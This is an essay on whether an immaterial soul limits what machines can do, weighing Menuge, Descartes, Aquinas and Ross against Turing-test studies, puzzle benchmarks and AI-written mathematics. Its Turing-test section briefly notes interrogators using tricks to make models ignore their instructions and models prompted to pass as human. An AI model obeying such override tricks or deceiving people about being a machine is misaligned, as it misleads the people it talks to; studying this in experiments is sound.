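# Whether the human soul limits what machines can do, and when machines might match humans at every task

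## What would a soul have to do to stop machines from matching humans?

A soul here means an immaterial part or principle of a human being that believers say accounts for thought, will or life. The belief is far older than computers, but it has come up again in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do tasks for which people need intelligence. Some people argue that no machine will ever do everything a human can, because humans have a soul and machines do not. Others forecast that machines will match humans at every task within decades. Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, names among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects artificial systems to meet or exceed human intelligence in all areas sometime this century.

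The claim about the soul concerns whether a machine could ever match human performance, and the forecast concerns when one will. A person who believes that nothing rules out such a machine can still expect it to take a thousand years. It is also consistent to believe that the soul reserves a single task for humans and to expect machines to take over nearly all paid work by 2050. But if even one human task is permanently beyond machines, every predicted date for matching humans at *every* task is wrong.

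### Views of the soul and the mind

Substance dualism holds that mind and body are distinct things and that the mind is immaterial. René Descartes gave the view its classic modern form in the seventeenth century. He held that mind and body act on each other, so that light striking the eye causes the mind to see, and a decision in the mind causes the arm to move. Menuge, a philosopher who defends the existence of the soul, leans towards a version of dualism in which the whole soul is present in every part of the body.

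Hylomorphism, the view of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, holds that the soul is the form of the living body, not a separate thing housed in it. Catholic Insight's *Nova et Vetera* compares the soul to a triangle's three-sidedness, which makes the figure a triangle but is not located somewhere inside it. A hylomorphist therefore does not need to picture the soul as a second object that pushes on the brain.

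Physicalists hold that everything about a human being, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. On this view, thoughts and decisions are things that brains do.

Epiphenomenalism, a view of the mind more than of the soul, holds that conscious experience is something over and above the physical but has no effect on the body. On this view, the brain produces both the feeling of pain and the cry, and the feeling does nothing to cause the cry. Epiphenomenalism matters here because people tend to run together the idea that experience is non-physical and the idea that it affects the body.

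*Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of American adults believe humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. A third of atheists agree, which suggests that respondents do not all mean the same thing by it. Philosophers are more divided. Of the 1,733 who answered the question in a 2020 survey (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. Not all non-physicalists believe in a soul, since the label also covers epiphenomenalists and others who think only that physics leaves out consciousness.

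### The argument in four premises

People who appeal to the soul seldom spell out every step between "humans have a soul" and "machines will never match us". The full argument needs four premises:

1. Humans have an immaterial soul.
2. The soul makes a difference to human performance, meaning what others can observe a person do, whatever goes on inside.
3. No machine can produce the same performance by other means.
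4. No machine will have a soul.

From these it follows that some human task will stay beyond machines.

The argument works only if people use the soul to do some task that nothing without a soul can do. If the soul helped people make moral judgements, and machines could not fold laundry, those two facts would not show that lacking a soul limits machines.

Menuge discusses *modus ponens*, the rule of logic that lets a person infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". A logic student can write a proof that this rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose, for example, someone claims that the student needs her soul to write this proof, and that no machine will ever write one.

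A physicalist rejects premise 1 and replies that the student wrote the proof with her brain. If so, a physical thing has already done the task, and the lack of a soul cannot be what prevents another physical thing from doing it. Something else might prevent it, for example if nobody ever learns how to build anything as capable as a brain, but that argument does not involve the soul.

Someone can also believe in the soul and reject premise 2. An epiphenomenalist would say that the student's experience of seeing the point is real and immaterial, but that her hand would have written the same lines without it. A religious believer might say that the soul gives the student her moral worth and survives her death, but that her brain produces the proofs. Neither has any reason, so far, to expect a machine to fail.

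Rejecting premise 3 means accepting that the soul guides the student's hand, but holding that there are other ways to arrive at a proof. For example, a person who multiplies two large numbers understands what she is doing, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer by switching circuits on and off. The fact that humans do a task one way is only weak evidence that it can't be done another way, so premise 3 needs support beyond premises 1 and 2.

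Finally, someone may accept that only a thing with a soul can write the proof but reject premise 4, because a machine might have a soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that a God able to unite souls with human bodies could presumably unite them with computers too.

A critic needs to refute only one of the argument's four premises to defeat it. But the defender has an advantage, because the conclusion is only that *some* task will stay beyond machines, and it doesn't specify which. If a machine writes the proof, the defender can point to a different task. No list of things machines have done can refute the claim outright, though each addition leaves the defender with fewer tasks to point to. The claim becomes testable once the defender names the task.

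### Performance, understanding and experience

Much of the religious and philosophical criticism of AI concerns whether it thinks, understands or feels, rather than how well it performs. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Note on artificial and human intelligence, grants that AI can produce new text and images with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses what humans can do". In *AI*, an article on the Note in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) writes that AI "performs tasks, but it does not think". In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems may imitate language and analytical skill, and may even simulate empathy, but do not understand what they produce. He adds that they feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what friendship is.

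Machines could still match humans at every task even if all of this were true. For example, if consoling a friend means finding words that leave the friend less desperate, an imitation may be good enough. Leo allows that imitated empathy can be "at times genuinely helpful", though he warns that it can also mislead people into thinking that there is someone there. If consoling means grieving with the friend, a machine that feels nothing fails, however well chosen its words are, but only because the task has been defined to include feeling. The missing feeling may matter a great deal to the friend, but it doesn't limit how well the machine can perform.

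The same distinction runs through the debate over the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the empirical question of whether a computer can do well in this game from the conceptual question of whether doing well would show that the computer thinks. Two well-known thought experiments bear only on the conceptual question. In Ned Block's Blockhead, a machine converses by looking up a stored reply to anything someone might say. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rulebook. Of the 1,031 philosophers who gave PhilPeople a view on the Chinese room, 67.1% said that it does not understand. Both thought experiments assume that the answers are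 as good as a human's, so they give no evidence about what machines will fail to do.

A defender of the soul can argue that a machine's lack of understanding must eventually show in its performance, as Menuge does at one point. He concedes that systems trained on large amounts of text can generate output that an unaided human would need intelligence to produce, and that such a system can find *modus ponens* in its training data. But he denies that it has insight into why the rule is true. To show the difference, he says that a system retrained on a barrage of fallacious reasoning will drop the rule, whereas a student who has followed the proof will keep it through months of bad arguments.

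This is the right kind of claim for the four-premise argument because it concerns something an observer could check. But the comparison seems uneven. Retraining changes the internal settings that produce the system's answers, which is closer to altering the student's brain than to lecturing her. A fairer test would be to show the system the bad arguments without retraining it and see whether they change its answers. Even if they did, that result would cover only one kind of system, and premise 3 is about every machine that anyone could build.

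### A limit in principle and a difficulty in practice

The argument from the soul needs a limit in principle, which is a barrier that no amount of time, money or engineering could remove. Menuge concludes that the powers he assigns to the soul are likely beyond any "adaptive physical system" in principle, and he counts the human brain, taken by itself, as such a system. If he is right, a brain without a soul would lack these powers too.

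Proofs again show how different the two ideas can be. A proof in a formal system is a finite string of symbols, and a simple program can check whether each line follows from earlier lines by the rules. A machine could therefore, in principle, generate every possible string, shortest first, and check each one. If a theorem has a proof in the system, the machine will eventually find it without needing any insight. This method does not establish truths that have no proof in the system.

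The method is useless in practice because there are too many strings to check. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50ⁿ strings of length *n*. For *n* = 100, which is a very short proof, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. To find useful proofs, a machine must have some way to search the promising places first, and whether one can be built is an engineering question.

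A machine's failure at a task does not show that machines cannot do it, because the field is moving fast. Leo begins his remarks by warning that any statement about AI risks becoming outdated quickly. It is also a mistake to conclude that machines will soon do a task because it is possible in principle, as the search through strings shows finding proofs to be.

### What "every task" can mean

Whether machines have matched humans at every task depends on what counts, and people who use the phrase do not all mean the same thing by it. They differ on at least four points:

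- **Cognitive work only, or physical work too.** A machine can draft a contract without leaving the computer it runs on. To rewire an old house it needs a body, and a good one. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across cognitive work, leave physical tasks out.
- **The typical human or the best one.** Matching an average adult at mathematics is a much lower bar than matching the leading specialist in each branch of it.
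- **One system or many.** A single system might do everything, or there might be thousands of specialised machines, each of which does one job. On the looser reading, it is enough that for every task some machine can do it.
- **With or without a condition on cost.** A machine that does an hour of a lawyer's work for a million dollars has matched the lawyer's performance and threatens nobody's job. Surveys of AI researchers often build cost in, as when they ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

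These choices affect the forecasts far more than they affect the argument from the soul. A cost condition can move a forecast by years, but it is irrelevant to a barrier that money could not remove. The argument also isn't helped if the work takes many machines instead of one, because a task is not beyond machines if at least one machine can do it.

Whether machines must match the typical human or the best one matters to both sides. Menuge draws one of his examples from the greatest achievements of human thinkers, including Einstein's theory of gravity and Gödel's theorems in logic. Setting the standard this high helps his case, because he needs only one task that machines will never do. But almost nobody who has ever lived could have produced those results, and on his view all those people had souls, so a soul is evidently not sufficient for such work. A defender of his view then has to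 explain why a soul is necessary, and why whatever else Einstein had that other people lacked could not be enough by itself.

If any premise of the argument from the soul fails, the soul gives no reason, on any of these readings, to think that machines can never match humans. There might still be other reasons, including some from mathematical logic that do not mention the soul. The failure would also leave open when machines might match humans. Forecasts of 2045 and 2300 both assume that it is possible, so removing an objection to that possibility does not favor either date.

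## Which tasks have been said to need a soul, and can machines now do them?

Premise 3 of the argument from the soul is that no machine can match, by other means, what a person does with a soul. Some people who believe this have named specific tasks. Descartes described two in 1637, clearly enough that anyone can check whether present machines can do them. Menuge named five powers in December 2025, but for several of them it is hard to say what a machine without the power would fail to do.

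### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes imagines machines that look like human beings and imitate human actions as closely as practically possible. He thinks two tests would still show that they were not human.

One test is conversation. Descartes grants that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what someone does to it. It might ask what a person wants when touched in one place, and cry out in pain when touched in another. But he denies that it could vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, "as men of the lowest grade of intellect can do".

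The other test is the range of things a machine can do. Such machines might do many things as well as people or better, just as a clock keeps time better than anyone can, but they would fail at others. Descartes thinks reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He therefore thinks no machine could have enough different parts to act in every situation of life as reason lets people do.

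These are good tests for premise 3 because Descartes compares the machine with any human at all, so a defender of the premise cannot object that machines fall short of the most gifted people. But his claim about range sets only a practical limit, and the argument from the soul needs a limit in principle. He calls a machine with enough parts to match human range "morally impossible", which in his time meant too improbable to take seriously in practice.

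Descartes's reason for the claim has also failed, as Menuge's own praise for the inventors of the computer shows. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a machine whose function could be changed by changing its punched cards, and Turing later described a single machine that can emulate any other computer if it has the right program. One arrangement of parts can therefore do an unlimited number of different tasks. This doesn't refute Descartes's predictions, since there might be no program for sensible conversation, or none that copes with every situation, and only experiments can settle that.

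### Conversation

Turing's imitation game is the nearest thing to an experiment on Descartes's conversation test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported such an experiment on large language models, which produce text from patterns learned in a vast body of writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer replication.

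In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two hidden witnesses at once, one a person and one a machine, and then picked the one that seemed human. In the main experiment, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The researchers told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were given some background facts and told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In the replication, 205 people played 396 games of fifteen minutes each.

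| Machine | Persona | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

An interrogator who cannot tell the machine from the human will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% counts as a pass. People sometimes quote a different standard, that the machine must fool 30% of interrogators after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's five-minute figure was part of a prediction about machines around 2000, and that his own question was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretends to be a woman.

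The low scores for ELIZA show that interrogators could usually spot a weak machine. The low scores for models without a persona are harder to interpret. Interrogators judged mostly by style and the flow of the conversation, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. A model could therefore reply sensibly to everything, which is all Descartes asked for, and still lose because it sounded like a machine.

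Bergen drew a different lesson from the low scores, suggesting in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A later experiment in Finland is relevant because the model wrote its own role. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the participants read, asked it to write instructions for an imitator, and used those instructions in every game.

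The researchers expected the model to fail and registered that prediction in advance. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though judges typically asked only about five questions. Seventeen judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided. The sample is small enough that the judges' true accuracy could be about two in three. Still, judges did worst when they relied on colloquial language, the cue that many of them trusted most.

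Machines now seem to pass Descartes's conversation test in writing, at the standard he set. Longer or harder tests might still expose them. Jones and Bergen have not used experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, run games lasting several hours, or offered prizes for correct answers. Their interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. But failing to see through a trick question does not show that a person or a machine is unable to converse.

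### Range

Nobody can test a machine in every situation of life, but a researcher can put it in situations it has not met before. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, does this with small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model of that name scored 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage which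 information stays available to the model.

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. The higher score also matters for premise 3, because the premise covers every machine that could be built, and the surrounding software is part of the machine. Neither score comes close to settling Descartes's claim about range, because puzzles on a screen are a tiny part of life. His prediction about range still holds because engineers have not yet built a machine that can do everything an ordinary person does in a day, but his argument about separate parts no longer supports it.

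### Insight into truth

The first of Menuge's powers is insight into why a statement is true. Besides his argument about retraining, he objects that a language model which has found *modus ponens* is right only by accident. If its training data had consisted of fallacies, the same method would have led it to "affirming the consequent", the mistake of inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q. He compares the model to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but can't be used to tell the time.

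What he denies the model is mostly inner understanding. An observable failure would follow only if machines had no reliable way to tell the good rule from the bad one, and they do have one. Each statement, P and Q, is either true or false, which leaves four cases, and a short program can work through them all:

| P | Q | If ((if P then Q) and P), then Q | If ((if P then Q) and Q), then P |
|---|---|---|---|
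| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | **false** |
| false | false | true | true |

*Modus ponens* comes out true in every case, and affirming the consequent fails when P is false and Q is true. A program that fills in this table will reject the fallacy no matter how many examples of it people have collected. Unlike the stopped clock's reading, the program's answer depends on what it is meant to track. The program will mark a student's logic homework correctly even if, as Menuge could reply, it doesn't know what its table means.

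### Recognising an infinite loop

A colleague of Menuge's put two entries in the index of a book: "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader soon notices the loop and gives up. Menuge argues that a computer following the same instructions normally goes back and forth until a user or the operating system stops it. He calls the reader's ability "meta-insight" and thinks it requires self-consciousness.

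A program can easily escape from the index, despite what this seems to predict about its performance, by keeping a list of the entries it has visited and stopping when it reaches one already on the list. The same idea works for many other loops. If a computer receives no outside input and does nothing at random, its next step depends only on its present state, meaning the contents of its memory and its place in the program. If a state ever repeats, the computer will repeat the same cycle forever. A monitor can detect this without storing every state by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. Once the program is in a cycle, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one, and the two are in the same state.

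Other programs run forever without repeating themselves, such as one that counts upwards and uses more and more memory as the numbers grow. A monitor can catch many of these too by examining the code. For example, Menuge mentions checking whether the variable that should end the loop ever changes.

No program can catch all of them. Turing established this in 1936, and the usual modern version of the proof is short:

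1. Suppose that there is a program, H, that reads any program together with any input and always answers correctly whether that program will stop or run forever.
2. Use H to write another program, D. D reads the text of a program and asks H what that program would do with its own text as input. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program as H.

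This limits machines in principle, but it would support premise 3 only if humans were free of the limit, and there is no evidence that they are. The proof shows that each detector misjudges some program, though another detector may well judge that program correctly. To do better than every detector, a person would have to judge *all* programs correctly.

Even for some quite short programs, nobody can tell whether they will loop forever. Mathematicians know how to write one that checks whole numbers in turn and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, is false. Anyone who could always recognise an endless loop could read this program and settle the hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians have failed to do.

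Menuge accepts most of this. He writes that some instructions may be too complex for anyone to tell whether they loop, and gives the US tax code as a possible example. He also accepts that an added "error-handler" can usually detect a loop in another program. But he still claims that humans get out of loops differently. Following the philosopher John Lucas (though not his better-known argument from Gödel's theorem), he says that a machine is defined by its instructions, so adding an error-handler makes it a different machine, while a person who notices a loop remains the same person.

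Even if Menuge is right about identity, an engineer can build the error-handler in from the start, and the machine will then leave the loop without help. Whether it counts as one machine or two makes no difference to when it stops. Menuge also says that people sometimes leave a process because they are fed up with it, without knowing whether it would have ended. A time limit has the same effect on a machine. Escaping an infinite loop therefore does not seem to be a task that only humans can do.

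### Free will

Menuge argues that awareness of a loop would not be enough to escape it, since a person might notice that she is repeating the same steps and still keep repeating them. She also needs an active power to redirect what she does. A machine's next state, he says, is only the passive result of its earlier states, perhaps with some chance added. Humans can decline to follow any rule, as drivers do when they speed and hunters do when they shoot at "No hunting" signs.

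His evidence comes from psychology. At a noisy party, he can choose to listen to one friend. In a 2002 experiment, people had weaker emotional reactions to disturbing images, and less activity in brain regions associated with emotion, when they deliberately reinterpreted the images than when they simply looked at them. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to turn their attention elsewhere when they felt the urge to repeat a pointless action, and found changes in their brains after ten weeks.

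None of these cases identifies a task that a machine would fail. Menuge says that a speech processor could learn to pick out his friend's voice and suppress the others, and objects only that "this is not what I am doing". A machine can also process the same image differently when given different instructions. Menuge replies that therapy works only if the patient decides to follow the instructions. That is a reasonable point about patients, but it concerns where the decision comes from. A program with several goals can also abandon an instruction when another goal outweighs it. If a defender answers that the program is merely obeying a deeper instruction, both sides still agree that the machine can perform the act, and they disagree about its source.

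### Knowledge of necessary truths

Menuge, following Kant, argues that a physical system can never be justified in claiming that something must be true. It learns only from the particular things it has met, so it can justifiably claim only that a rule has worked so far. A logic student, by contrast, can see after a finite number of examples that *modus ponens* holds in infinitely many cases. Menuge's explanation is that the student perceives abstract objects without using the senses, and that these objects cannot act on a computer because they do not exist in space and time.

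No collection of examples proves a universal statement, so mathematicians prove such statements by other means. One such statement is that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². It holds for *n* = 1, because 1 = 1². If it holds for some *n*, then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². So it holds for the next number as well, and hence for every number. Whatever a mathematician perceives while writing such a proof, the result is a finite text that covers infinitely many cases, and a program can check each line of it.

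Menuge's claim that a machine "could never be justified" is about whether the machine is entitled to believe its results. If the power also affects performance, machines should be bad at mathematics, and the year since he wrote has severely tested that prediction.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the original tier had 50 problems and the later score is on a set of 43, which Epoch AI described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) after it found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections alone could hardly explain so large a rise. But models are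 graded on an answer that a computer can check, so a high score does not show that the model could write out a proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing what it said were proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae reports that the manuscripts were in 372 groups of related results and all came from a model OpenAI had not released to the public. The claims listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis.

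Mathematicians have checked only part of this. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised another 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean check.

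A Lean check is strong evidence, but only for the statement in the Lean code. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge University later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. The same article covers three further claims from 26 October. OpenAI released two of the proofs and withheld the third, which runs to 1,147 pages, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

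This counts against the idea that only a soul can establish necessary truths, even if every result without a Lean check turns out to be wrong. The machine would still have written many valid proofs of universal statements, as long as the Lean code matches OpenAI's description of it. Menuge can maintain that the machine doesn't know these statements are necessary, but he can't use that to predict which proofs it will fail to write.

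### Creativity that does not recombine

Menuge's claim about the last of the five powers comes closest to a prediction about how machines will perform. He grants that machines can recombine existing works and explore a well-defined space of possibilities, as AlphaFold2 did when it learned to predict the shapes of proteins. He denies that they can form a concept with no precedent or change the assumptions of a whole field. His examples of humans doing so include Leonardo da Vinci's design for a flying machine and Einstein's curved space-time.

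He gives two reasons. The first is "model collapse". When researchers repeatedly trained a language model on its own output, the text degraded, and by the ninth generation a passage about English architecture had turned into one about jackrabbits. The second is that humans can abstract a concept such as *green* from green things they have seen and apply it to things they have never seen, such as a green sun.

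Model collapse shows that one way of training models goes wrong. It doesn't show that a model can't produce anything new if it has a way to tell good output from bad. In mathematics, a proof checker provides this, since it rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Creativity of the higher kind is also hard to define. In Menuge's reconstruction, Leonardo reasoned that since there are flying creatures and there are machines, perhaps there can be flying machines. That looks very much like a combination of two existing things. If Leonardo's idea counts as a leap, a machine that joins two distant ideas should get the same credit. Without a rule for telling leaps from combinations, a defender could call any machine's success a combination after the fact.

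Menuge proposes testing whether an AI can generate coherent alternative worlds when given only what it can physically derive from the actual world, equivalent to what humans acquire through the senses. He conjectures that it would fail, but he did not run the test. Its fairness depends on what the input includes. Tolkien took in many books through his senses, including the old legends he drew on for Middle-earth. If an AI may read too, it has the sort of input that current models have. If it may not, a fair test would require a human author to invent a world without ever having heard a story, and it is doubtful that anyone could.

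The mathematics results give mixed evidence on creativity. One of the 26 October claims is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so if the disproof survives checking, the model did more than extend what experts already believed. According to Infobae, several mathematicians also suspect that the model itself generated some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion, and OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. But two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies. Solving an open problem is also a smaller achievement than producing a new theory of gravity. No machine has yet produced anything that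 physicists rank with general relativity, so this part of Menuge's prediction is more untested than refuted.

### What machines still fail to do

The remaining failures could in principle support premise 3. On the standard harness, the best model falls well short of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, while people can solve every puzzle. In mathematics, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and says it failed to solve thousands of them. Human mathematicians have also failed to solve many of those, so the model's failures on them do not show a gap between humans and machines.

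Machines are more clearly weak at explaining their results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Competent mathematicians explain their proofs to each other every day. However, Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

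A machine's failure in conversation seems to give a defender of the soul a better argument, because it involves experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. People who have never climbed might fail as well, so the model's failure need not mean that it lacked a soul. Researchers have used the same kind of game to see whether human outsiders can pass as members of a group, and even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, which is no evidence that they lack souls. ChatGPT 5.2 later passed as a Finn in the experiment described above, though with different judges and a different procedure.

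The lack of a soul also does not obviously explain the differences among these failures. It is unclear why it would let a machine prove a theorem but stop it from writing a readable account of the proof. Machines also fall far short of humans at physical work, where the obstacles include motors, sensors and a shortage of suitable training data.

### Success without understanding

A defender of the soul can accept every result so far and still argue that a machine's success does not show that it understands anything. Descartes allows for this reply when he says that a clock keeps better time than people do but cannot reason.

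The reply may well be correct. A proof checker can confirm a proof without any understanding, so a correct proof is weak evidence that its author understood it. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a machine has produced the same performance *by other means*, which contradicts premise 3. They have therefore conceded that the task does not require a soul. If they give the same reply to every future success, they have given up the claim that the soul limits machines' performance.

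Menuge concludes that humans are "fundamentally different kinds of beings than machines". That could still be true if machines did every job, so he would not have to give up his belief in the soul.

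## Can the intellect be immaterial without limiting what machines can do?

Menuge thinks that the soul's powers affect what people can do. Other defenders of an immaterial intellect argue only that thinking is not a physical process, and some grant that a physical process could produce the same results. They can still believe that people use the intellect when they write a proof, and so accept premise 2 in a weak sense. But the argument from the soul also requires a task that nothing without such an intellect can do.

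### Aquinas on universals

In question 75 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the intellect is immaterial because it can know general kinds, or universals. A person who looks at a stone sees that stone, with its own size, shape and place, but she can also think about what a stone is, and this thought applies to every stone. Aquinas believed that matter makes a form individual, so the form of a circle becomes one particular circle when it is drawn in chalk. If the intellect contained matter, it would receive forms in the same way and would know only particular things.

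In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) defends this kind of argument with examples about mental images. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 1,002, but anyone who can count understands the difference. Feser extends the argument to anything a scientist might find in the brain. Even if neurons fired in a ring whenever someone thought of circles, the ring would be just another particular, slightly imperfect circle.

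The philosopher Robert Pasnau objects that Aquinas confuses what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. A thought about a red car is not red, so a thought about something immaterial need not be immaterial. Feser replies that Aquinas makes a different inference. A thought about circles applies to every circle, just as the universal does, and Feser holds that nothing material could do this.

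That inference is valid, but a physicalist can dispute the premise by pointing to the printed word "circle", which is made of ink but applies to every circle. Feser answers that words are linked to concepts only by convention, among people who already have the concepts. So the disagreement is about whether brain activity can have a meaning that nobody gave it, which philosophers have not settled.

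These arguments don't concern the results a machine can produce. A short program can test whether a set of points lies on a circle by checking that they are all the same distance from a centre, and it will work even for circles nobody has drawn. A follower of Aquinas will deny that the program has the concept of a circle, but has no reason to expect it to give wrong answers.

### Ross on addition

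Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, bases a similar argument on determinacy. In his sense, a process is determinate if it is definitely one function, such as addition, and not some incompatible rival. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, reduces the argument to three steps, which come to this:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning by *modus ponens*, is determinate.
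2. Physical processes never are.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

For step 2, Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented a function called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* equals *x* plus *y*. Otherwise, it equals 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

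Suppose people have only ever used a calculator for numbers below 57. Every answer it has given fits both addition and quus. Someone can rule out quus by entering 68 and 57 and seeing that it gives 125. But some other function will always match addition on every case so far and differ later. Ross's example is, in effect, a function that gives the ordinary sum for 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that. On this rule, 68 and 57 make 125 today and will make 126 then, but no calculator will last long enough for anyone to check.

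Ross thinks that nothing in the calculator, known or unknown, makes it an adder and rules out the rival, so it does not really add. He thinks a person who adds 68 and 57 is definitely adding, even if she makes a mistake, so her thinking must be more than a physical process. A critic might say that people only approximate addition too. Ross answers that the critic must have addition definitely in mind to deny that anyone does it.

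Peter Dillard gave the main published reply in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), and Feser's 2013 article describes and answers his objections. Dillard thinks the examples show at most that we cannot tell from our evidence which function a machine computes. There could still be a fact about which one it computes. He also points out that computer engineers build and-gates and or-gates, and that the two kinds of circuit are definitely different. Feser answers that whether a circuit is a working and-gate or a faulty example of something else depends on what its designer intended.

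A simple circuit supports Feser on this point. It outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit is an and-gate, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low voltage stands for "true", the same circuit is an or-gate, because its output is true whenever at least one input is true.

But physics seems to determine more than Ross allows. He says that rival functions might differ only in what a machine would have done in other circumstances. A complete physical description would cover those circumstances too, including the ones in which a wire burns out. For example, an engineer can predict from the circuits of an eight-digit calculator that it will show an error if someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. But she can't tell from the circuits whether the calculator has failed to add or has correctly followed a rule on which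 "error" is the right answer. To call it a failure, she needs a standard for what the calculator ought to do.

So Ross's argument seems to depend on where such standards come from. Some physicalists appeal to the practices of a community, and others to the purposes for which parts of the brain evolved. It is unclear whether any of these accounts works. It is also unclear how an immaterial intellect would do better, since Kripke meant his puzzle to apply to what goes on in a person's mind as well as to her behaviour. Feser responds that Kripke's points about sensations and mental images do not apply to the intellect, which Aquinas's followers have always distinguished from both.

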